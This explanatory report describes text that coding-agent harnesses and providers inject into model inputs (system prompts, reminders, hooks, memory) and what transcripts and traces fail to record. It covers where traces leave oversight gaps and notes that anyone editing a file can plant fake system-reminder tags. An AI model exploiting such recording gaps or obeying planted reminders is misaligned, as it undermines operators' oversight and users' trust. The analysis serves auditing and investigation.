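# Context that AI agents receive but traces do not record

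## What does a model receive on each call, and what does a trace record?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can read files, run commands and carry out a task over many steps. The model's behavior depends on the text it receives, and the user writes only a small part of that text. The agent software adds standing instructions and status notes, the company that runs the model adds its own instructions, and memory systems add notes from earlier sessions. People who later investigate why an agent acted as it did usually rely on a stored record of the run, which often lacks some of the text the model received.

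The harness is the software around the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the layer that turns a stateless model into a working agent. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which uses a model named Claude, are harnesses for programming work. The provider is the company that runs the model and answers requests to its API, the interface other programs use to reach the model. OpenAI and Anthropic are both harness makers and providers, but the harness and the provider add different text at different times.

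*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by LangChain, a maker of agent tools, in which changing only the harness raised task completion on one benchmark from 52.8% to 66.5%. Some of the changes may not have been to text, so the figure does not measure the effect of added text alone.

Injected context is text that the harness, the provider or a memory system places in the model's input and that the user did not write for that run. It comes in five kinds. System prompts are standing instructions that the harness puts before the conversation, and they usually have more authority than the user's messages. Reminders are short instructions or status notes that the harness inserts during the conversation. Provider instructions are text that the provider adds after the harness sends its request. Retrieved documents are files or passages that a search step selects and the harness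 copies into the input. Memory entries are notes from earlier sessions that a later session loads.

### The stateless call

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, each with a number), produces more tokens, and keeps no memory of the exchange for the next call. If an agent needs thirty calls for a task, its harness must therefore supply the full context each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to send the full conversation history with every call, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same practice in Codex.

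The harness assembles an input and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, such as a command that lists a directory. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its result to the previous input, and sends the whole input to the model again.

Three fields of a Codex request matter most here. The instructions field describes how the model should behave as a coding agent, the tools field defines the tools it may call, and the input field lists messages, tool calls and tool results. Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. From highest priority to lowest, OpenAI's roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier replies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the ranking prevents developers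 and users from overriding system-level rules. Anthropic's API has user and assistant messages and a separate system field. On recent models, a harness can also insert a system message partway through the conversation, with the same authority as the system field.

A role does not identify an author. In Bolin's example the user types one sentence, asking for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex can put four items ahead of it in the input list:

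- a developer message about file permissions and network access
- developer instructions from a settings file, if there are any
- "user instructions" that Codex gathers from several sources, if there are any
- a description of the working directory and the command shell

Codex gives both the gathered instructions and the directory description the role "user", although the user typed neither for this request. Someone who assumes the role identifies the author will think the user typed text that came from a file or a template.

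The model then calls a tool to read the README. Codex appends the model's reasoning, the tool call and the text of the file to the previous prompt, and sends everything again. Because the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, the provider can reuse earlier computation. Each request also contains the earlier inputs, so saving the latest request preserves them all. This holds until the conversation grows too long and Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter substitute.

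Some APIs can store the conversation for the harness. With Anthropic's message threads, a beta feature, later requests send only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI's API accepts a reference to a previous response for a similar purpose, but Codex did not use it when Bolin wrote, partly to support customers who do not let OpenAI retain their data. When a harness relies on this storage, no later request contains the full input, so a reader has to piece it together from several requests.

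### Five places to take a record

A trace is the stored record of an agent run's model calls, tool calls and their results. Each timed entry, such as one model call, is a span, with attributes such as the model's name. A run can be recorded at five points between the user and the model: the user's screen, the session transcript that the harness saves, the exported trace, the request body, and the final input after the provider's additions.

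Anthropic's *Explore the context window* follows a short task that shows how much these differ. A user of Claude Code types "Fix the auth bug where users get 401 after token refresh" (401 is the code a server returns when a request lacks valid credentials). Claude reads four files, searches the code, edits two files, runs the tests and reports success. For every item in the model's input, Anthropic gives a token count and marks whether the terminal shows it in full, as a one-line notice, or not at all. The counts are representative of a typical session, so they are useful mainly for comparing proportions.

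Before the user types anything, the model's context already contains seven items totaling 7,850 tokens. They include a 4,200-token system prompt, 1,800 tokens of project instructions and 680 tokens of notes that Claude made in previous sessions. The screen displays none of this. The user's request adds 45 tokens. With one tool call per step, the task takes nine model calls, so the harness sends those 7,850 tokens nine times.

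By the end, the conversation contains about 19,700 tokens. The screen showed 2,245 of them in full: the request, Claude's analysis, the two edits and a closing summary. Another 9,370, mostly file contents and test output, appeared only as notices such as "Read auth.ts". The remaining 8,070, which never appeared, were the startup text and reports from a formatting program that ran after each edit.

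The session transcript contains much of what the screen left out. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's computer so that the user can rewind or resume the session. The 2,400 tokens of auth.ts, which the screen reduced to a notice, should be in that file as a tool result. Anthropic does not list the system prompt among the file's contents.

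An exported trace goes to a monitoring system, where engineers watch for errors, delays and cost. A common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a span for a model call to include the operation name and the provider, and recommends including the token counts and the reason the output stopped. Recording is opt-in for system instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls, because OpenTelemetry considers this content sensitive and often large.

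With those defaults, a trace of the auth task would show nine model calls and eight tool calls with their timings, but it would not include even the user's sentence about the 401 error. From the input token counts, a reader could tell that a lot of text went in, but not what it said. Under the conventions, a trace should record at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document that a search step returns, which it can do without including any of the document's text.

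An operator (whoever runs the harness and keeps its logs) can record far more by turning on content capture. Even then, the recording software may truncate messages, and OpenTelemetry allows custom code to modify them before they are stored in the span. Harnesses also have their own telemetry settings. The conventions had only "development" status in this version, and a later OpenTelemetry notice headed *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for the current text.

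The request body is all the data the harness sends to the provider for one model call. In the auth task, it contains the system prompt, the tool definitions, the project instructions, the memory notes and every tool result so far, with the roles the harness gave them. Unless the provider stores part of the conversation, everything the harness supplies to the model must be in the request body.

Some of what Codex sends to OpenAI's server is encrypted and unreadable. The server returns the model's reasoning to Codex as an encrypted block with a readable summary, and Codex sends the block back on the next call for the server to decrypt. After a compaction, Codex also holds an encrypted item that represents the model's understanding of the earlier conversation.

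A request body also covers only one call in one conversation. In a follow-up to the auth task, Claude hands some research to a subagent, which runs in a second conversation with its own input. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. The main conversation's request bodies contain that result, but not the files or the subagent's 900-token system prompt.

The provider turns the request into the model's final input. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server decides the order of the system message, the tools and the instructions, and fully controls the content of the system message. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, when a request includes tools, the API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any developer-supplied system prompt. This prompt opens with a sentence telling the model that it has tools for answering the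 user's question. The harness did not write that sentence, and the request body does not contain it.

Anthropic's *Token counting* gives sample counts of 14 tokens for a greeting with a one-line system prompt and 403 for a one-sentence question with a single weather tool. The messages differ and the tool's definition accounts for some of the gap, so the figures suggest that other tokens were added but don't show how many. In May 2026 Anthropic also noted that counts may include tokens it adds automatically for "system optimizations" and does not bill for.

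Providers also remove text. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears older material from long conversations. This happens on Anthropic's servers before the prompt reaches the model, while the developer's program keeps the unedited history. A log of request bodies will then include text that the model did not receive on that call.

In all these cases, a record lacks everything that enters after the point where it is taken, and its design and settings determine how much it keeps of what entered before. The default trace of the auth task can therefore be taken at a point closer to the model than the screen and still contain less of the conversation than the screen shows.

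The table applies the rule to one example of each kind of injected text. An exported trace counts here only if the operator has turned on content capture.

| Kind | Example | Records that could hold the text |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Claude Code's core instructions | Exported trace, request body, final input; the transcript only if the harness saves it there |
| Reminder | A note that a file Claude read earlier has changed on disk | Exported trace, request body, final input; the transcript only if the harness saves it there |
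| Retrieved document | A passage that a search tool returned | Transcript, exported trace (perhaps only an identifier and a score), request body, final input |
| Memory entry | Claude's notes from previous sessions | Exported trace, request body, final input; the transcript only if the harness saves it there |
| Provider instruction | The opening sentence of Anthropic's tool-use prompt | Final input |

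### Three meanings of "hidden"

People use the word "hidden" for text that the user does not see, text that is missing from the trace, and text that the operator cannot obtain at all. These senses are easy to confuse, but a text can be hidden in one sense and not in the others.

Text is "hidden from the user" only in the sense that it does not appear on the screen. The user may still know what it says. The project instructions in the auth task, for example, come from a file named CLAUDE.md, which somebody on the project wrote. Anthropic points out that the user can also run Claude Code's /context command to see a breakdown of the current input by category. Other hidden text does surprise users. If Claude adds a "Co-Authored-By" line to a saved change and nobody on the project asked for one, the rule may have come from a reminder that Claude Code inserted.

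When text is missing from the trace, the gap is in that one record, and the operator can often fill it by changing a setting or looking elsewhere. For example, a default OpenTelemetry span omits Codex's model instructions, but OpenAI keeps the built-in ones in Codex's public code repository. The default trace also omits the user's sentence about the 401 error, which is on the screen from the start.

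Operators cannot obtain some of the text that a model receives. OpenAI's server adds a system message to the input on its side, so no harness setting can capture it. The same is true of the unbilled tokens that Anthropic mentions. Operators can store encrypted reasoning in full, but they cannot read it. Anthropic's tool-use prompt is a borderline case. It is absent from every request body, but Anthropic publishes the template, with a placeholder for the formatting instructions. An operator can therefore recover part of the wording, but nothing in the request log confirms that a given call used that version.

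## What do harnesses add before the user's first message?

Claude Code loads seven items before the user's first message, and they differ in size and in who wrote them. The sizes below come from Anthropic's walkthrough of the auth task.

| Item | Tokens | Contents | Usual author |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | Core instructions on behavior, tool use and formatting | Anthropic |
| Memory file | 680 | Notes from earlier sessions | Claude |
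| Environment details | 280 | Working directory, operating system, shell, whether the project uses Git | Claude Code, from the user's machine |
| Tool names | 120 | Names of tools on connected MCP servers | Makers of those servers |
| Skill descriptions | 450 | One line for each available skill | Whoever wrote the skill |
| Global instruction file | 320 | Preferences for all of the user's projects | The user |
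| Project instruction file | 1,800 | Conventions, build commands, notes on the code | The project's developers |
| Total | 7,850 | | |

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect outside tools to a model. A skill is a stored set of instructions for one kind of job, such as committing and pushing code. Claude gets the full text of a skill only when it uses that skill.

The first input totals 7,895 tokens, including the user's 45-token request, which makes up about 0.6%. The system prompt makes up 53%, and the two instruction files another 27%. The user or a colleague wrote the instruction files, but on an earlier day and perhaps for another task.

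These counts are illustrative and date from May 2026. The real sizes depend on how long a project's instruction files are and how many tools the user has connected. The terminal does not show this input, and a trace of the same session could contain all seven items or none.

The list has no separate line for the definitions of Claude Code's built-in tools, such as those for reading files and running commands. *Prompt Assembly Pipeline*, an unofficial analysis of Claude Code, puts tool definitions at roughly 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. If Anthropic's figures exclude these tokens, the user's share of the first input falls to between 0.25% and 0.35%.

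### A system prompt built from parts

An outside developer captured the whole system prompt on 9 December 2025 and published it as *Claude Code System Prompt*. Much of it covers manners and working habits, with instructions to keep answers short, avoid emojis unless the user asks for them, edit existing files rather than create new ones, and keep a to-do list with a special tool. It also forbids time estimates in plans. A user of that version who asked for a schedule and got only a list of steps might have attributed the omission to the model's character, when the prompt caused it.

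Other passages in the captured prompt depend on the session. One block has slots for the working directory, the platform and the date. A section near the end applies to the code editor VS Code and requires the model to write file names as clickable links. Claude Code presumably leaves that section out when it runs in a terminal. The published text is therefore a good example of a Claude Code prompt, but other users' prompts that week may have differed.

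Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source code in spring 2026. Outside developers who read it found that Claude Code always includes some parts of the prompt and adds others only under certain conditions. For example, it adds a line about the reply language only if the user has set a language. The code also had two versions of the advice on how much to write, a fuller one for Anthropic's employees and a terser one for everyone else.

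According to *Prompt Assembly Pipeline*, Claude Code builds its prompt by joining about 65 fragments into 17 sections. Eight sections stay the same throughout a session and cover topics such as identity, tool rules and tone. The other nine can vary with the user's memory notes, environment, language and connected tools. The fixed sections go first so that the provider can reuse earlier computation, as with Codex's growing prompts. *Transparency & Trust*, a companion article about version 2.1.88, estimates the fixed part at 2,750 tokens and the variable part at 700 to 7,700.

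These unofficial figures need some caution. *Prompt Assembly Pipeline* places the project's instruction file inside the system prompt, for example, while Anthropic's documentation has it arriving separately, as a user message. The general claim that the prompt varies is much safer, because Anthropic's own documentation supports it in several places:

- **How the agent starts.** Anthropic offers a library, the Agent SDK, for building other agents on the same foundations. Unless the developer chooses a prompt, Anthropic supplies a minimal one that covers tool calling and omits Claude Code's security and safety instructions. Claude Code's own command for non-interactive runs uses the full Claude Code prompt. Two automated jobs could thus run the same model on the same task, one with those safety instructions and one without.
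- **What the user adds or replaces.** A user can append text to the system prompt for a single launch, or supply a replacement. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* warns that a replacement overwrites the default.
- **Where the agent runs.** In a Git repository, Claude Code normally adds the current branch, file status and recent commits at the end of the system prompt. Elsewhere it has nothing to add.
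- **How tools load.** By default Claude Code lists only the names of MCP tools and fetches a full definition when a task calls for it. One setting makes it load every definition at the start. *Transparency & Trust* estimates 200 to 500 tokens per definition, so twenty tools would take 4,000 to 10,000 tokens.

Feature flags are harder to observe from outside. A feature flag is a setting that a program fetches from a remote server, which lets its maker turn something on or off without releasing a new version. According to *Transparency & Trust*, Claude Code fetches flags when it starts, and some of them affect the prompt. If so, Anthropic can change the prompt between a user's sessions without changing the version number.

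The article reports 757 names, but some of them are names of usage events, so there are fewer than 757 flags. Many have opaque code names, which the article takes as a sign of experiments on users, but that is a guess. The code shows that Anthropic could give different wording to two users of the same version, but not how often it has done so.

The system prompt also depends on the Claude Code version. *Prompt Assembly Pipeline* found fragments appearing, disappearing or changing in nearly every release between 2.1.81 and 2.1.88, and Claude Code updates itself by default. A version number in the trace narrows down what the system prompt could have been, but an investigator would also need the flags, settings, launch command and state of the machine to know what it was.

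### Instruction files

Instruction files are easier to recover, since many are in the project's repository. Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md in the working directory and every directory above it. Anthropic explains that it joins all the files it finds instead of letting one override another. An organization's file comes first, then the user's, then the project's. A developer can also keep a private CLAUDE.local.md, which comes after the CLAUDE.md in the same directory. If two files conflict, Claude may follow either one.

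All this text reaches the model as a user message after the system prompt, so an investigator who extracts only the system prompt from a request body will miss it. As in Codex, the "user" role does not identify who wrote the text. The clearest example is the organization's CLAUDE.md file, which administrators install on developers' machines. Developers can use a setting to skip other CLAUDE.md files, but not this one.

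The text that the model receives can differ from the CLAUDE.md file on disk. Claude Code removes some HTML comments, so maintainers can leave notes in the file without using tokens. It also loads any files that CLAUDE.md imports, such as a README referenced as "@README", and an imported file can import others, up to four steps deep. Some imports point to files in the user's home directory, which the project's version history doesn't cover. Opening CLAUDE.md at the right commit is therefore not enough to reconstruct the message.

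Other coding agents use a file called AGENTS.md for the same purpose. Claude Code has been able to read this file directly since version 2.1.277, released on 18 September 2026 according to *Claude Code Memory*, a page on a personal site. By default, it reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or any directory above it.

Because of that condition, two developers working on identical code can have agents with different instructions. Suppose a team keeps its rules in AGENTS.md, and one developer puts a few private notes in a CLAUDE.local.md file that stays out of version control. Claude Code then ignores AGENTS.md for that developer but still loads it for everyone else, even when they all have the same commit, the same version of Claude Code and the same model.

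Before version 2.1.281, turning off telemetry (usage reporting) could prevent some sessions from loading AGENTS.md.

Claude Code can use hooks, usually small scripts that it runs at fixed moments, to report which instruction files it loads. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes an event that passes a script the path of each CLAUDE.md or rules file and the reason it loaded. The event does not fire when Claude Code reads AGENTS.md directly. In the example above, a log built on this event would list the private notes but not the team's rules, even for sessions that loaded those rules. An interactive session does print a line naming the AGENTS.md file, so the user may see that it loaded even though the log omits it.

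### Subagents start with other instructions

A subagent's separate conversation normally begins without the main system prompt. According to Anthropic, the subagent instead gets a prompt written for it, some details of the environment, and a task message from Claude, usually along with the instruction files and Git status.

In the follow-up to the auth task, the user typed "Use a subagent to research session timeout handling, then fix it". The subagent's first input was 3,790 tokens long: a 900-token system prompt, the 1,800-token project file, 970 tokens about tools and skills, and a 120-token task message. The input did not include the user's sentence, because Claude had written its own version of the request, which asked for research into session timeouts but not for a fix.

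Subagents also differ in the context they start with. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, which searches code, and its Plan subagent both start without the CLAUDE.md files and the Git status, which keeps them fast and cheap. Anthropic gives the example of a project rule to ignore a directory named "vendor". Explore starts without that rule, so if it matters to the search, Claude has to repeat it in the task message. If Claude leaves it out, someone who later finds Explore reading files in that directory might wrongly conclude that the model disobeyed the project's instructions.

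A developer who defines a custom subagent writes its system prompt in a file and can leave most CLAUDE.md files out of its context. An organization's administrators can also install subagent definitions, which override a developer's definition of the same name.

Subagents don't receive the conversation so far or the main session's memory notes. The exception is a fork, a subagent that inherits the parent's system prompt, tools and entire conversation.

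The prompts also vary considerably in length. *Prompt Assembly Pipeline* reports that a typical subagent prompt is about 3 kilobytes, compared with 20 for the main agent's. It lists around 600 characters of role instructions for the general-purpose subagent and up to 4,500 for one that verifies other agents' work. These figures are also unofficial, though Anthropic too describes the general-purpose prompt as brief.

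In a run with subagents, "the system prompt" could mean the main agent's prompt or a subagent's. A complete copy of the main agent's prompt will not explain what a subagent did, unless the subagent was a fork.

### Text from hooks

A hook can add text as well as report on what loads. The hook may come from the user, the project, an administrator or a plugin maker. If it runs at the start of a session, Claude Code wraps the text it returns in a system reminder and places it before the first prompt. The reminder does not appear as a chat message, but Claude Code saves the text in the session transcript.

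In one of Anthropic's examples, a script supplies the current branch, the files with changes not yet committed to Git, and the issue that the developer is working on. This text may not exist until the session begins. An investigator can find the script in the settings and run it again, but a week later the branch and the issue will probably be different.

The model does not always receive all of a hook script's output. If the output exceeds 10,000 characters, Claude Code saves it to a file and gives Claude the path and a preview of at most 2,000 characters, without asking Claude to open the file. A script could therefore log that it returned 30,000 characters of project rules when the model received less than a tenth of them.

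In non-interactive runs of Claude Code, a startup hook can supply the first user message, whether or not anyone has typed a prompt. If someone has, their prompt follows as the next turn. Both messages have the role "user", although a person typed only the second.

The system prompt from December 2025 also instructed the model to treat feedback from hooks as coming from the user. Anthropic nevertheless advises people who write hooks to phrase the added text as plain facts, such as "The deployment target is production", because text that resembles a system command can trigger Claude's defenses against prompt injection (an attempt to plant instructions in a model's input). Claude may then show the user text that would otherwise stay hidden.

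### Codex as a comparison

Codex assembles its first input from similar materials, as Bolin's account showed. *Always-loaded context mechanisms in agent harnesses*, an early-stage personal research note, finds the same broad roles in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. Its author leaves open whether the makers developed them independently or drew on shared early practice.

Codex also has startup hooks. According to *Codex CLI Hooks Deep Dive* (2026), an independent guide, Codex puts whatever the hook script prints into the model's context word for word before the first turn. Claude Code, by contrast, adds its reminder wrapper to the printed text.

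Outsiders can look up more about Codex's built-in instructions than about Claude Code's. Codex's instructions are public, so anyone who knows which version ran can find the default wording and compare it with earlier versions without capturing any requests. Anthropic's walkthrough gives the size and purpose of Claude Code's system prompt but not its text, so outsiders have had to capture the prompt from a running copy or work from the leaked code.

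The public repository covers only the text that ships with Codex. It doesn't include a user's settings, the instructions Codex gathered on that user's machine, or the output of hooks during a run. To see those, an investigator needs a record from the run itself, such as the request body.

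## What do harnesses insert during a run?

Harnesses keep adding text after the user's first message, and much of it is reminders. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 coding tasks in three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid). Reminders, which users could not see, appeared in 158 of the tasks.

Harness makers add text this way because models follow their opening instructions less reliably as a session gets longer, and because changing those instructions partway through is expensive.

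### Opening instructions fade

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OPENDEV, an open-source harness that repeats individual rules from the system prompt during a run, just before the decisions they govern. Bui gives the example of an agent whose system prompt tells it to run the tests after every edit. The agent does so for the first few turns but stops after 20 tool calls, when file contents and command output have accumulated, although the instruction is still in its input. Bui saw failures like this consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls and thinks the model's attention shifts toward recent text. OPENDEV repeats only the relevant rule because repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would waste tokens.

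Bui gives no figures for the decline, but Ding and colleagues found a similar one. For most of the models they tested, the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule fell as the number of turns rose, though Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception. Distance from the system prompt may be only part of the cause, because longer runs also give a model more chances to break a rule, and harder tasks probably take more turns.

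*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence against the simplest version of Bui's explanation, that models follow the latest instruction. It tested nine models with conflicting instructions in different parts of the input. Overall, the models followed system prompts, project files and user instructions more often than tool and skill descriptions, an order that does not match their positions in the prompt. This was a small pilot and did not test reminders inserted during a run, so recency could still matter for those.

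### How OPENDEV's reminders work

Suppose an agent calls the tool that ends the task while one item on its to-do list is unfinished. OPENDEV has eight detectors that check the conversation for situations like this before the next model call. When one fires, OPENDEV looks up a template by name, fills in details such as the unfinished item, and appends the resulting reminder to the conversation, so it is the last thing in the model's next input.

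Other detectors look for five or more file reads in a row, a second attempt at something the user has refused, or a failed tool call with no retry. For failed calls, OPENDEV chooses one of six templates based on the error type. If an edit failed because the file had changed, for example, it inserts a reminder to read the file again and retry. Bui reports that this worked substantially better than an earlier, generic "try again" message.

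OPENDEV also limits how often it repeats reminders. It sends the reminder about unfinished items at most twice, error reminders at most three times in a row, and some others only once. Before Bui added these limits, some reminders fired at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them. Once a reminder reaches its limit, OPENDEV lets the agent stop. An agent that tries to quit early could therefore be sent back to work twice and allowed to stop the third time, even though its to-do list and the rules haven't changed. To explain the difference, an investigator would need to know how many reminders OPENDEV had already sent.

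OPENDEV gives reminders the role "user". Bui also tried the system role in early experiments, and reports that models complied noticeably more often with user-role reminders. Bui attributes this to models treating a recent user message as something that needs a response, and another system message as background.

The evidence for this is thin. Bui does not report compliance rates, the number of runs, or which models were involved. The paper is also inconsistent about what OPENDEV does, since its section on error recovery describes the harness inserting that guidance as a system message.

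A proper test would also have to account for what the model would have done anyway, since an agent that returns to its to-do list after a reminder might have returned without one. Huang and colleagues ran tasks with a rule withheld to see how models behaved by default. On rules that went against those defaults, each of the 12 models in their main test scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower than it did overall.

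Ding and colleagues scored reminders and system prompts separately, but the two contained different rules, so the scores don't show whether delivering a rule as a reminder makes models more likely to follow it. In both Droid and Kilo, all eight models were more likely to follow every rule in the reminders than every rule in the system prompt. For MiniMax-M2.1 in Droid, the figures were 62% and 45%. But a system prompt usually contains more rules, and breaking one is enough to fail. When rules were counted individually, the same model followed 88% of those in reminders and 93% of those in the system prompt.

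### Prompt caching

The second reason for reminders is cost. Claude Code puts the fixed parts of its prompt first so that providers can reuse earlier computation, which is called prompt caching. Anthropic's cache covers the tool definitions, then the system prompt, then the messages, and the stored part must match the new request byte for byte. If one word of the system prompt changes, the stored computation can't be reused for the rest of the system prompt or any message after it.

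If Claude Code had put an updated token budget in the system prompt before the last call of the auth task, Anthropic's servers would have had to process nearly the whole conversation again. Putting it in a note at the end would have added a few dozen tokens. Bui estimates that caching, which avoids this reprocessing, cuts the cost of the stable part of OPENDEV's system prompt by about 88% over a session.

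According to Anthropic's *prompt caching*, Claude Code adds the instructions for plan mode and for skills as conversation messages so that the cached prefix of the prompt stays intact. *Claude Code Treats Its System Prompt Like Infrastructure*, an outside analysis, describes a similar change to two tool descriptions. These used to list the available agents and commands, and each update to a list broke the cache, so Anthropic moved the lists into user-role messages marked as system reminders.

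Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends the same approach to other developers. With this approach, the system prompt changes less during a session, so a copy from the start stays accurate for longer but contains less of what the model was told.

### System messages in mid-conversation

Developers who followed this advice once had to put such notes in user messages. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a more open method, in which the harness adds a message with the role "system" to the end of the conversation and the stored prefix stays valid. In June 2026 the feature worked only with Claude Opus 4.8, and only on Anthropic's API and the version of it on Amazon Web Services. A harness that reached Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud still had to use another role.

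A system message added mid-conversation cannot come first or fall between a tool call and its result. It overrides the original system prompt from that point on, and later system messages override earlier ones. Anthropic advises adding a new message rather than editing or deleting one already sent, because changing a sent message would break the cache. Outdated instructions therefore stay in the conversation alongside their replacements. Someone who reads only the system field of the last request may see instructions that had already been overridden.

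Anthropic's and Bui's advice on roles could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Anthropic recommends the system role for facts and limits that should hold even if the user asks for something else, because system messages take precedence in a conflict. Bui is concerned with whether the model acts on a reminder at all, and most of OPENDEV's reminders don't conflict with anything the user wants.

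In practice, models do not always give the system role priority. When Ding and colleagues tested direct conflicts between an opening system prompt and a user's request, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the system prompt in only 55% of cases. The test was small, used an older model, and included no mid-conversation messages.

### The main kinds

**Plan mode.** A user can switch Claude Code into a mode in which the agent should plan the work without starting it. *Claude Code System Prompt for v2.0.14 (Vanilla>Output Style)*, an anonymous capture of a version from October 2025, shows that Claude Code used a reminder inside the user message to tell the agent not to make edits or use any tool that did more than read, and that this ban overrode all other instructions. Ronacher (2025), a software developer, found that Claude Code also inserted a prompt to get the agent to write its plan to a file, and could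 find no other enforcement.

OPENDEV instead hands planning to a subagent that has no tools for editing code. A reader could tell from a list of that subagent's tools why it changed nothing, whereas in Claude Code the reason might appear only in the reminder.

**Changed files, token budgets and editor state.** A harness can insert reminders about conditions it detects during a run. Anthropic's examples for mid-conversation messages include files changing on disk, a token budget falling below a threshold, and a user turning automatic approval on or off. A harness connected to a code editor can pass on the open file or the selected lines in the same way.

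Harnesses insert **hook results**, such as the formatting reports in the auth task. Hooks can also block an action, and in OPENDEV, a hook script that blocks a tool call can send the agent the reason.

**Continuation prompts** keep an agent working when it would otherwise stop. If OPENDEV's agent replies without calling a tool while items remain on its to-do list, the harness prompts it to continue. Codex's goal command also uses continuation prompts, so the agent can keep working toward a goal without user input. A long run may therefore contain many turns that look like user replies but came from the harness.

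Some reminders also grant permission. Anthropic describes a mode in which a system message gives Claude standing consent to launch expensive workflows with several agents. The harness repeats a short version every several turns and sends a notice when the user leaves the mode. If a record of the run omits these messages, Claude could appear to have launched the workflows without permission.

### Who wrote the reminder?

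Harnesses often put reminders in the same message as someone else's text. *Claude Code Demystified* reproduces a request in which the first block of the opening user-role message is a reminder containing the project's CLAUDE.md. A program that analyzes "user messages" would attribute those instructions to whoever typed the request.

The plan-mode reminder is even easier to misread. It begins by stating that plan mode is active and that the user does not want Claude to "execute yet", but Anthropic wrote that sentence, and the user may only have pressed a keyboard shortcut. A third-person reference to "the user" in a user-role message is a useful clue that the message contains text from the harness.

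When a harness attaches a reminder to a tool result, a reader or the model can mistake it for part of a file or a command's output, so harnesses warn the model. OPENDEV's system prompt includes a note that tool results and user messages may contain `<system-reminder>` tags with information that the system added automatically. The leaked Claude Code prompt has a similar note, which adds that the tags are not directly related to the message or result they appear in.

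However, the tags are ordinary text, so anyone who can edit a file the agent reads can type them. Anthropic tells developers to put web pages, retrieved documents and other outside content in tool results, not in system messages, where the model would treat it as the operator's instructions. A harness that attaches its reminders to tool results puts trusted instructions where untrusted text belongs. The model then has to tell real reminders from planted ones by their wording and context. Putting reminders in separate system messages avoids this problem, because text in a file cannot change the role of the message that contains it.

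The system role can also mislead readers about who wrote a message. If a user types a request while Claude is busy, Anthropic suggests passing it on in a system message after the next tool result. In its example, the user wants the changelog updated before Claude finishes. A search of user-role messages would miss that request, even though it came from the user.

OPENDEV also has an optional step in which one model reasons about the task without access to tools. OPENDEV then adds that reasoning to the conversation as a reminder for the model that acts. If this reminder has the usual user role, it reaches the acting model looking like a message from the user.

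### Instructions not to mention a reminder

Some reminders also discourage the model from talking about them. *Claude Code Output Style Diff*, an anonymous capture from August 2025, shows a reminder that ends with an instruction not to respond to the added context "unless it is highly relevant to your task". The user's request for a haiku about the date immediately follows. The instruction has an innocent purpose, since a user who wants a haiku does not want comments on project rules, but it also makes the model less likely to reveal that it received those rules.

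Ding and colleagues list confidentiality among the things reminders can cover, and they derive their scoring checks from the instructions in each run. A model could therefore earn points for not disclosing a reminder. That may be one reason for the high scores on reminders, because not disclosing something takes no extra work. Huang and colleagues found that failures were concentrated on rules that require the model to do something.

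In its June 2026 guidance on mid-conversation messages, Anthropic does not ask developers to keep the messages secret. It recommends plain statements of fact, as it does for text from hooks. Anthropic says it trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even when they appear in the system role, so wording such as "ignore what the user said" is less effective. OPENDEV's note about reminder tags contains no request for silence either.

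Outside developers have described Claude as trained to follow reminders without mentioning them, but neither of these documents confirms that. The wording of reminders also varies between harnesses and versions, and providers can add their own after the harness sends its request. If an agent never mentions a reminder, that is only weak evidence that it did not receive one.

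## Which harness additions do transcripts and traces keep?

Claude Code exports no traces unless someone configures it to. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference for Claude Code's telemetry in autumn 2026, lists separate settings for different kinds of exported content. Most of them don't affect reminders or the system prompt, so an operator can turn on several and still capture almost none of the text that Claude Code added.

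### Default spans

Claude Code creates spans only if the operator enables telemetry and tracing (still a beta feature) and chooses where to send the data. It then creates a span for each user prompt, with spans for the model calls and tool calls beneath it. Like a default OpenTelemetry span, a model-call span contains only metadata, such as the model's name, timing and token counts. For the auth task, the trace would contain a placeholder instead of the user's sentence, along with the sentence's length, 56 characters.

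Three settings add content to these spans: one for the user's prompt, one for tool arguments such as file paths and shell commands, and one for tool output. With the tool output setting on, the trace would include the text of auth.ts. But Claude Code records output only for some tools, and only when the call succeeds. If a call fails, the trace includes the full error message only if the operator has also turned on the setting for tool arguments. None of the three settings adds the system prompt, the project instructions that load at startup, or the reminders.

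Claude Code can also export an event log, which contains a little more about hooks. Since version 2.1.280, the log has recorded how many characters of context the hooks returned and how many outputs exceeded the 10,000-character limit. In the auth task, an operator could find out how much text the formatting hook returned after each edit, but not the text itself. The log's "user prompt" event can be misleading because Claude Code records one even for turns that it starts on its own.

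Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Cowork, an agent in the company's desktop app, describes a smaller set of events. These events contain only metadata by default, and none of the listed fields holds system prompts or reminders.

### Detailed tracing

Reminders appear in spans only under what Anthropic calls detailed beta tracing. If prompt logging is also on, the spans include the new user messages, tool results and system reminders sent with each request, as well as a preview of the system prompt.

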